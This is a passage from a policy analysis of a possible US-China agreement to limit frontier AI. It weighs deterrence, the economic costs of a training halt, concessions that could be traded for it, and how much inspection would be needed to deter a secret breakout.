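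Such fears do not rule out a deal, because fear of losing makes a government more willing to pause, even though desire to win makes it less willing. In the earlier example, where winning was worth 10, losing −4 and a joint pause 0, a government preferred a safe race at even odds to a pause. If it thinks losing would end its political system, and so values losing at −20, the same race is worth −5 and it would rather pause. It would accept a pause in which the rival had up to a 25% chance of secretly breaking out and winning.

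This changes if the government is confident of winning. With an 80% chance, the race is worth 4 even if losing is worth −20. The frightened government would also be quick to leave a pause if it suspected cheating, as Jervis would expect, because its payoff from being exploited would now be −20 instead of −4.

### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

These fears rest on the assumption that a country far ahead in AI could impose its will on the other. Fearon doubts this because each country could still destroy the other's cities. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon suggests that the stronger side usually won clashes between great powers before nuclear weapons, but that a clash is now more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about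 the outcome can therefore hold out against a stronger one.

A country could escape this only by destroying its rival's nuclear forces in one strike or by stopping every weapon the rival launched. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads and destroy them at almost the same moment, and it could never rehearse the attack. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success.

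The defender would also respond. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose its moves by private coin tosses, which no system could predict. If its rival had near-perfect missile defences, the defender could smuggle a bomb in or release one from an underwater drone near a port.

Fearon allows that AI could still give a country some advantages. It could help a country seize territory that its rival doesn't consider vital, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also don't protect a government from propaganda, which a party worried about its own rule may fear most. Fearon expects AI to make influence campaigns more damaging, but he thinks they will produce distrust and division, not obedience. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves, so his argument lowers the expected gains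 from winning but doesn't address the danger of losing control.

The table uses Gan's formulas to show how a smaller prize would change the zone. It assumes that each country expects to get 70% of the control by racing, that a pause carries a 10% danger, and that the value of survival is 1. It lists the share of control each country would demand under a joint pause. A zone exists if the two demands total no more than 100%.

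| Danger of racing | Value of control | Share each country demands | The same, if pausing saves no development costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4 | 51% | 68% |
| 12% | 1 | 0% | 66% |
| 40% | 4 | 22% | 38% |
| 40% | 1 | 0% | 13% |

If racing is dangerous, a bargaining zone exists in every case, and a smaller prize widens it. If racing is fairly safe, the result depends on whether pausing saves development costs. If it does, Fearon's view turns an empty zone into a wide one. If it saves nothing, the two countries still demand a combined 132%, because a pause then offers almost nothing to offset their conflicting hopes.

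If winning an AI race would bring a smaller advantage, a state would also lose less if its rival cheated on an agreement. Jervis thought cooperation most likely when a state would suffer little if its rival cheated but a great deal if the agreement collapsed. If nuclear deterrence survives and an AI race is dangerous, the United States and China would be in roughly that position.

### Beliefs that matter more than the facts

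Mueller, in the same collection, focuses on what leaders think AI can do rather than what it can do. Even if a first strike is impossible, a leader who believes that a rival is about to become capable of one may still attack its data centres. Jervis gives an example of how beliefs about the same weapon can differ. In the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought that America could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, but supporters thought that this would make catastrophe "all but certain".

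Mueller's point means that Fearon could be right and the bargaining zone could still be empty. In the first row of the table, two governments that both value control at 4 demand 102% between them (51.2% each, before rounding), whether or not control is worth that much. If only one of them stopped believing in a decisive advantage, its demand would fall to zero and the other could have the 51% it wanted. This result depends on the saving in development costs, and it would last only until the doubtful government changed its mind.

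Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power of AI. But he doubts that Washington could do much to calm such fears, because AI companies attract investment by promising enormous power. Trump's foreword, with its talk of reshaping the global balance of power, also makes those fears harder to calm. Mueller also notes that Beijing may not share the belief. It could be content to let Americans build the most advanced systems first, then copy them and put them to better use, or it could doubt that Washington would control what an American company had built.

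### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Sabotage made having no deal less valuable in Root's model, and countries can also threaten it as a deliberate policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in this position, and want governments to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on how such a conflict would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

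In Gan's formulas, such a threat could create a zone for the two governments that could not agree because each demanded 51.2% of the control. If each expects sabotage to reduce the value of a race by 0.1, each demands only 48.4%. That reduction is small, about 4% of what each thought the race was worth. But the threat has to end once a country complies, or it also makes a pause less attractive.

Successful deterrence could also make a treaty less useful. If both countries held back for fear of sabotage, they would already be in something like a pause, and an agreement would add little except inspections and fewer attacks.

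Mueller's chapter contains several reasons to doubt that the threat would work so neatly:

- Outsiders would struggle to tell how close a project was to success, so they might strike too late or over nothing.
- America's AI industry is large and spread over many companies. Crippling it would take a major attack, which the United States could trace and might answer with force.
- A small covert attack would be easier to deny, but might achieve little.
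- The country that is behind may not mind if its rival retaliates in kind. Mueller and two colleagues compare this to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen.

The last problem means that sabotage threats would not affect both sides equally. The leader has more to lose, so the threats would shift the zone in the follower's favour. Fearon's argument suggests a further objection, which is that if a lead in AI is not decisive, a government that bombs data centres to prevent one is risking nuclear war over a threat that does not exist.

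### Preventive war and promises of restraint

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing exposes a country to three dangers: its rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of AI. American officials talk most about the first. On war, Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its systems. A country falling behind might also let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

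The danger of war leaves more room for a deal. Suppose the race carries a 12% chance of losing control and a separate 9% chance of an equally ruinous war, which a pause would avoid. The total danger is then about 20%. By the earlier calculation, the two countries' expected shares of control could add up to 156%, rather than 137.5%, before their optimism ruled out a deal.

The 9% is invented, and experts disagree widely about the real figure. Mueller expects deterrence to keep preventing major wars because the costs of such wars are so obvious, and worries more about small attacks that escalate. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, in which case an American sprint to win that race could provoke China into joining it.

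The United States could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) presents this as a way to make preventive war less likely, and stresses that the purpose is to benefit the United States. It notes that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a war.

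The United States would lose little by promising not to overthrow Communist Party rule if it had no plans to do so, and China's leaders might value the promise highly. Brundage and Werner recommend reassurance of this kind. The United States could offer it in return for China's agreement to a freeze that left America ahead.

It would be hard to make Beijing believe such a promise. A country usually makes a promise credible by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking it, but a decisive advantage could outweigh any such penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power left to do so. The next president might also have different aims, or the same president's aims might change once victory was in reach. Washington would also have to answer for American companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that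 Chinese military analysts treated the skills of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make it hard or impossible for America to attack its rivals in this way, including technical restrictions on what its AI can do. Many of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Weaker assurances might still be enough if Beijing doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or expects it to be temporary, because the assurances would only have to make war look like the worse choice.

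A limit on frontier AI would rely less on promises of restraint, but such promises would somewhat weaken Beijing's reason to accept a limit. The more Beijing trusted an American promise of restraint, the less it would fear losing the AI race, and the less it would give up to end the race.

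## Economic stakes and what could be traded

The economic cost of a limit depends mostly on whether it stops companies from training new models or from selling the ones they have. Most AI revenue today comes from existing models, so a halt in training would leave it in place for a while, whereas a restriction on use would cut it immediately.

### What the United States would lose

Anthropic published its accounts in late 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, more than 11 times that of a year earlier. By the end of October, annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). That figure combines usage charges and subscriptions, which customers pay for models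 that already exist.

Those models seem to bring in more than they cost to run. Sacra, an investor research site, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter at $9.9 billion, including some for purposes other than serving customers. Revenue was about $7 billion higher than that total, though the company also has salaries and other expenses to pay.

A company in this position could survive a training halt for some time, but perhaps not for many years. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages roughly $117 billion a year after the first year. Revenue of $81 billion would cover the first year's commitments but not the later ones. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity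 it doesn't use, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Revenue might well keep growing during a halt, since many businesses haven't yet adopted existing models. But Anthropic isn't counting on that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. An agreement that also stopped the rivals would remove much of this worry. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

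The stakes for the wider economy are larger than one company's revenue. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year, equivalent to roughly 2% of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad or to things other than AI. If training halted, the data centres could still run existing models, but companies would lose money on capacity they had ordered for larger models, and suppliers would lose orders.

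Lenders and shareholders have bet on growth, so they could lose heavily even if current revenue held up. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank warns that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. A halt would probably lower those expectations. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November, then recovered part of it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that such swings have spread little to other markets so far, but that AI financing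 is making this more likely.

A fall in share prices would leave the data centres and models in place, so it would not itself reduce output. But a president would notice a $4 trillion fall long before a lower risk of catastrophe. The Bank thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world, so cutting that investment might help other borrowers a little.

### What China would lose

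China has invested less. Alibaba, one of its biggest spenders on AI, announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. The four American companies spent four times that amount in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Public spending adds to China's total, but the government's AI+ Initiative focuses on adoption. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

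A training halt might help with those targets, because Chinese companies are short of chips and could run existing models on the ones they now use for training. A rule against open release would hurt them more, since many win users abroad that way. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, notes that Chinese companies also sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

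| Limit | Main cost to the United States | Main cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Halt in new frontier training | Slower revenue growth, surplus data centres, lower share prices | The chance to catch up, and better American models to copy |
| Ban on releasing the strongest models openly | Small, since its best models are already closed | An important way of winning users abroad |
| Restriction on using existing models | Most current AI revenue | The plan to spread AI through industry |

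### What a limit would save

Racing is expensive too. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts that reached the press and are discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That spending includes the cost of running models for customers, so a halt would save only part of it. Deutscher reports that Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 because it had to buy computing capacity at short notice and at a premium. A slower race might avoid some of these rush purchases, but not those caused by growing customer demand.

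Because companies have already signed contracts they must honor, a government should count a larger saving from an agreement than its companies do. If Anthropic has to pay Google for chips it no longer needs, Anthropic saves nothing, but the money stays in the American economy, and the country still saves the electricity and the cost of making more chips.

A limit could also prevent an accident that would damage the market for AI. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, named weaker public trust as one way AI investment could threaten financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Suppose a serious accident would permanently destroy $4 trillion of market value, as much as the Nasdaq lost in that one week, and a limit would cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 5% to 2%. The limit would then save an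 average of $120 billion a year, about a sixth of what the four American companies will invest in 2026.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the limits of a purely commercial argument. If announcing the limit permanently cost shareholders $4 trillion, avoiding accidents would take 33 years to make up the loss. The commercial cost of accidents is a good reason to accept a mild limit that markets could absorb, but only larger dangers, such as war or loss of control, could justify a halt.

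### When a payment creates a zone

Because the losses fall unevenly, a limit may suit one country and not the other. Suppose a halt would be worth $100 billion a year to Beijing and would cost Washington $60 billion a year. Washington would refuse it without compensation, but any yearly payment from Beijing between those two amounts would leave both better off. If one country can pay the other, a deal can benefit both whenever one gains more from the limit than the other loses.

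Rival governments rarely pay each other in cash, but they can trade concessions, and a concession can be worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. Suppose an agreement limiting frontier AI would by itself leave the United States $60 billion a year worse off and China $100 billion a year better off. If China also made a concession that cost it $30 billion a year and was worth $65 billion to the United States, Washington would come out $5 billion ahead and Beijing $70 billion ahead. If the same concession cost China $110 billion, Beijing would lose $10 billion overall and there would be no deal.

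A concession must also give the receiving country something it wouldn't have had anyway. Washington licensed some chip sales to China in 2026 without requiring a limit on AI in return, so promising the same sales would add nothing to an offer. Threatening to stop them might bring China closer to a deal, but only by making China worse off without one.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper on technology races, shows why even a generous payment can fail. If the leader pays a follower the whole sum at the start, the follower can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments while continuing its own research, its lead grows until the follower can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and plans to resume racing just before that point. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying earlier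 still, and so on back to the first instalment. A halt that binds both countries avoids much of this problem, because the lead stops growing.

### What each side could offer

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing Washington could offer China in return for accepting a cap on training compute, but they would also make the cap much easier to break. The US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Running at 40% of its peak speed, a plausible rate for training, an H200 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A company using all 75,000 chips together would take about nine hours to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose.

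Renting chips to China would be safer for the United States than selling them, because it could cut off access. Washington could lift its November restrictions on rented chips for as long as China kept to a limit on frontier AI. Chinese industry would get the computing power, but Beijing might not want to rely on access that Washington could withdraw.

Beijing may not want to buy the chips. A US official said in July that very few H200s had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. China's government could be protecting domestic chipmakers or holding out for better terms. The Chinese executives Anthropic quoted would value the chips highly, but the government would decide what a deal was worth. Relaxing export controls on chipmaking equipment might appeal to Beijing more, because it would help China make its own chips. It would also be the hardest concession for Washington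 to reverse, because Chinese factories could keep using the equipment after an agreement collapsed.

Tariff cuts offered in exchange for a limit on AI would do little to make either country's AI more powerful, so they are unlikely to undermine the limit. But so far they have been too small to compensate for a major one. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the two governments renewed a pledge at their September summit to reduce tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods. A cut of ten percentage points would save importers about $3 billion a year, less than 4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. The two leaders also extended their trade truce by only two months, while a halt to frontier AI development might last years.

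China could offer the United States a secure supply of rare earths, which many electronic and military products need. China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply, according to China Focus, and restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. A lasting guarantee might be worth far more to the United States than tariff cuts. China could also suspend the supply if the United States cheated on the AI agreement.

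The United States could also give China access to American models. If Chinese users had access only over the internet, the United States could later end it, but it could not take back a copy of a model once it had handed one over. The Chinese government would worry about what Chinese citizens read in the models' answers, and American companies would worry that Chinese developers would train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation.

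China could promise to end that copying. This would strengthen a freeze, because Chinese companies would find it harder to catch up by training on American models' answers while American companies stood still. The value of the promise depends on how well Washington's November measures against distillation work. If they work, the United States already has most of what China would be offering. If they fail because copying is hard to detect, Washington would also struggle to tell whether China was keeping its word.

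### Sharing discoveries to discourage a race

Stafford and Trager also study a deal in which the leading state shares knowledge. In their model, two states do research on AI, and any discovery could be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the deal the leader offers, the follower stops its research, and each time the leader discovers something new, it shares an older discovery. The gap between them stays the same until the leader reaches the breakthrough. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to what they would have done without one, which usually means racing.

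If the leader shares knowledge in return for the follower leaving the race, the follower gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to win, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. Sharing knowledge can work where paying the follower in instalments fails, because the knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. That gives the leader a reason to continue.

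Whether a leader will share its discoveries in return for the follower not racing depends largely on how many discoveries separate them. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind won't race, sometimes even without a deal. If they bring moderate benefits and the breakthrough matters a great deal, the deal holds only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example it holds when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower only one behind would rather race, because it might win, and a leader three or more ahead would rather keep its discoveries, because the follower no longer threatens it. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the deal fails at any gap. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing to a quarter of its original level, the leader also refuses to share at any gap, so high stakes can make this kind of deal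 easier.

Some of these deals can hold when one side can't monitor the other, though Stafford and Trager don't model the case where neither side can. In one version of their model, the follower can do research in secret but may still choose not to if the breakthrough is probably many steps away, or if accidents are likely or costly, since an accident would also expose the secret research. In another version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule. This can work if each discovery is fairly unlikely to be the breakthrough and the chance and value of ordinary discoveries are both moderate. Even then, a leader who has a run of bad luck may have nothing to share, and the follower can't tell this apart from cheating.

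The result fits the present rivalry poorly. Governments frightened enough to want a limit may think that the next discovery could be decisive, and unverified deals are weakest in that situation. The deal also restrains only the follower, so American companies would go on to build the most dangerous systems, and Beijing would have to accept losing the race in return for older technology.

Stafford and Trager point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban only on spreading nuclear weapons. States without such weapons objected, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Today about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, skills from a reactor programme are also useful for making bombs, and some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite find that countries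 receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also finds that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. A side payment in chips or AI models would carry a similar risk of aiding military programmes, and the line between civilian and military uses is even less clear for AI.

### Should AI safety depend on trade?

If a limit on frontier AI would by itself leave one country worse off, that country would need some other reason to accept it, which is the case for linking AI safety to trade. The September summit covered tariffs, coal and rare earths as well as AI, but its main result on AI was a channel for reporting incidents, a commitment so small that neither side should need a concession in return.

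*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that the two governments should keep AI safety talks separate from their economic contest and should not trade tariff truces or chip access for promises about shared dangers. Beijing already fears that such talks are another attempt to contain its technology, and combining safety with export controls in one negotiation could deepen that fear. Offering chips in exchange for safety measures may also encourage stalling, because a government that would have taken a precaution for its own good then has a reason to wait for an offer.

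Linking an AI limit to a trade bargain also exposes the limit to disputes that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose the limit has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year, and the trade bargain has a separate 20% chance. The limit would have a 77% chance of lasting five years on its own, but only about a 25% chance if it collapsed whenever the trade bargain did.

Linkage makes sense for a limit that one country would otherwise reject, because a 25% chance is still better than none. If both countries would sign anyway, linkage only adds a way for the agreement to fail. Negotiators could reduce this risk by choosing concessions closer to AI, such as rented computing power, and agreeing to withdraw them only if a country broke the limit. A dispute over coal would then be less likely to restart the AI race.

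The record of economic pressure on China is discouraging, but it is better evidence about threats than about offers. The China Focus essay attributes the failure of tariffs and export controls to the two economies' dependence on each other, companies' ways around the restrictions, and Washington's demands for more than Beijing could accept. China would have less reason to evade an agreement that gave it something it wanted. The size of the demand would still matter, because if Beijing came to see a limit on AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, no plausible package of chips and tariff cuts would be enough.

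## Verification and the incentive to cheat

A government may want a limit on frontier AI, whether or not it is also offered chips or tariff cuts, and still refuse to sign because it can't tell whether its rival will comply. Monitoring can reassure it, but costs money and may reveal information that helps the rival. Both drawbacks reduce the gain from an agreement, so the range of enforceable agreements that benefit both countries can be much smaller than it would be if compliance were assured, or even empty.

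### What inspectors learn

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, although arming is expensive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse because inspectors would learn too much. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove it isn't arming can let inspectors in.

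In one model of arms control, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond with an arms race or a war. Inspections have to be thorough enough to catch secret arming in time, which sets a minimum level of openness. They also have to reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection scheme works, however much both states would gain from a deal.

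If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, the two states in the model could always make a deal, even if cheating would quickly produce a decisive weapon and the victim would be slow to respond. With good enough monitoring, the victim would learn of the cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. So the speed and power of AI don't rule out an agreement by themselves. The obstacle is that inspections would reveal more than whether a state is arming.

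Iraq shows how serious this obstacle can be. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. Inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived and question the office that guarded him, while the United States was supporting plots against him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide. If Beijing refused to open a data centre, Washington might find it just as hard to tell whether China was hiding a violation or protecting unrelated secrets.

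The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around this problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it couldn't accept them at its own sites. American negotiators later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was banned without revealing technical details of permitted ones. For AI, the equivalent would be a device that shows whether a data centre is training a forbidden model without revealing the company's methods or its customers' data.

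### The "dead zone"

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2025) place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their argument builds on *Dual Use Deception* (2023), their earlier article about how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so an inspector would have to examine them closely to tell them apart. But AI is built into so much of the economy and the armed forces that doing so would expose many other secrets.

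An AI inspector might need to see algorithms, training data and how a country uses its models, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They prefer an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware.

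Their argument is strongest against a ban on military uses. A limit on frontier training would apply to civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would only have to tell training from the everyday running of existing models, which depends on what the chips are doing, not who is using them. But they would still be working in buildings full of commercial and military secrets, so AI stays in the dead zone unless engineers can build something like the missile sensor.

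The R Street Institute concludes that Washington should talk to Beijing but not sign an agreement, because a country that breaks an agreement gains while the other is still constrained by it. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built warships without restriction, after its rivals had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

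Coe and Vaynman note that the naval treaties restrained spending on large warships for over a decade without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see one under construction. Japan's rivals knew it was leaving the treaties and could respond. The biological weapons treaty also had no inspections, but the Soviet programme stayed hidden. The Soviet case is a good argument against limits that nobody can check, but a weaker one against limits with working inspections.

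R Street also objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable internal numbers) is a poor guide to its ability. Chips are a better measure, because inspectors can count them and frontier training needs large numbers of them. But inspectors could use the count only to estimate what a country is able to train, and would need other evidence to find out what it has already trained.

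### How much monitoring would deter a breakout?

Gan calculates how much monitoring a halt would need and how much the two countries would pay for it. In the baseline example from the earlier sections, each country values mutual restraint at *C* = 2.5, a successful breakout at *T* = 3.2, a race at *R* = 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances at *S* = 0.6. Each therefore prefers the halt to the race, but would gain 0.7 more from cheating successfully than from mutual restraint.

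In Gan's game, the leading country proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses to comply or to advance in secret. If inspectors discover a secret advance within the response window, the other country can restart its own programme, and both end up in the race. If inspectors don't discover it in time, the cheater gets the full value of a breakout.

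Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a continuing secret advance, and *w* the length of the response window in months. The chance that nobody detects the advance in time is *e*^(−*mw*), so the expected value of cheating is

*R* + (*T* − *R*) × *e*^(−*mw*).

A country complies if *C* is at least this large. Rearranging gives the minimum level of monitoring:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

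In the baseline, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still, so the window at the start of the halt is 12 months and *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a secret project and would have a 32% chance of finding it in time. That is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses 1.5 compared with complying, about twice what it gains if it succeeds.

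The willingness to pay sets a maximum. If each unit of monitoring costs a country *η*, it will join only if *C* − *ηm* is at least *R*, so

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*.

Gan sets *η* at 27, which makes the maximum 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum is no higher than this only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ (1.5/27), or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the halt is worth.

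The model assumes that governments are risk-neutral, meaning they judge cheating only by its average payoff. At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter such governments, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. A defence ministry might insist on reducing that to 10%. Under Gan's formulas, this would take six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times the whole gain from the halt. Even if the two countries spent that whole gain on monitoring, inspectors would have only about a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time.

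### Why time runs out during a halt

In Gan's model, a halt freezes AI capabilities, but both countries keep building data centres, and their computing power doubles every six months. After two years, a secret project can use 16 times as much computing power. Because extra computing power has diminishing returns, research capacity rises only fourfold, but the follower can still reach the frozen frontier much sooner. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

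| Months into the halt | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the halt after paying for monitoring | Better than the race, worth 1.00? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9. Until then, both countries can do better by paying for enough monitoring than by racing. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would want to pay for them.

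How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If that cost halves, cooperation lasts through month 31.8, when the planned 36-month halt would end before a breakout could succeed. If the cost doubles, the critical window rises to 13.8 months, longer than the 12 available at the start, so no agreement can begin. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout. The same happens if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.

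Both countries could extend the agreement by committing to the same safety research and letting inspectors check it. In one of Gan's examples, this lowers the danger of the pause from 10% to 6.8%, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The research raises the value of compliance but not of a breakout, so the two countries can pay for more monitoring and need less of it.

Stopping the growth of computing power would address the problem more directly but would also hold back the ordinary use of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which has proposed a US-China slowdown called Plan A. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he warns that if such a deal collapsed, the race could resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. He would want the two countries to destroy any data centres they had built since the deal began. *Additional research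 for Plan A* reports a similar objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares the extra computing power to "dry tinder". It also suggests studying a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power rather than algorithms.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

In Gan's baseline, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because it has relied mainly on the leader's ideas, and the leader has now stopped. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could do its own research and catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would then take 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too much for an agreement to begin at the baseline cost of monitoring. At half that cost, the critical window is 3.45 months and an agreement could begin.

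For now, China's shortage of chips gives the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout. Selling China large numbers of chips as a side payment would shorten that time. Measures against copying could extend it. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. In Gan's model, cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead equals the first 12 months of full-speed progress. If it equals only the first six months, no agreement can begin at the baseline monitoring cost. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would weaken an AI advantage. That would make getting ahead less valuable and also make an agreement easier to enforce, since the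 victim of cheating would have longer to respond before the lead could be turned into power.

Even the baseline may overstate the danger of a follower's breakout, because it treats being overtaken as losing. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day can overtake the frozen leader, but the leader still finishes first after restarting on schedule, because its own research is much faster and the follower no longer has anyone to copy. The breakout therefore wouldn't be decisive if what matters is finishing first.

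Unequal prospects also make an agreement more fragile. If the leader would get 60% of the control in a race and the halt preserves that share, cooperation lasts only until month 2.9. At 45%, it lasts until month 25.7. The follower gains less from a halt when the leader keeps a larger share, so it has more reason to cheat and will pay less for monitoring. Washington may therefore be more willing to sign a halt that preserves the American lead, but such a halt may be harder to enforce on Beijing.

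### Too much danger, or too little

Greater danger usually makes a halt more attractive, but it can also make the halt impossible to enforce. Each country deters cheating by threatening to restart the race, and that threat isn't credible if the race is too dangerous to join. In one test, Gan replaces the baseline risks with those from the simulation, where a race that begins at once has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. By the payoff formulas, the race is then worth −0.2 to each country, while waiting is worth at least 0. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting, so no amount of monitoring would deter the rival.

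Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the threat of racing becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then enforceable until month 10.4 at the baseline monitoring cost. Before month 6.1, something other than that threat would have to hold the agreement together. Fear of catastrophe might be enough, because with these numbers cheating stops being tempting if a country that advances alone faces more than about a 29% chance of one.

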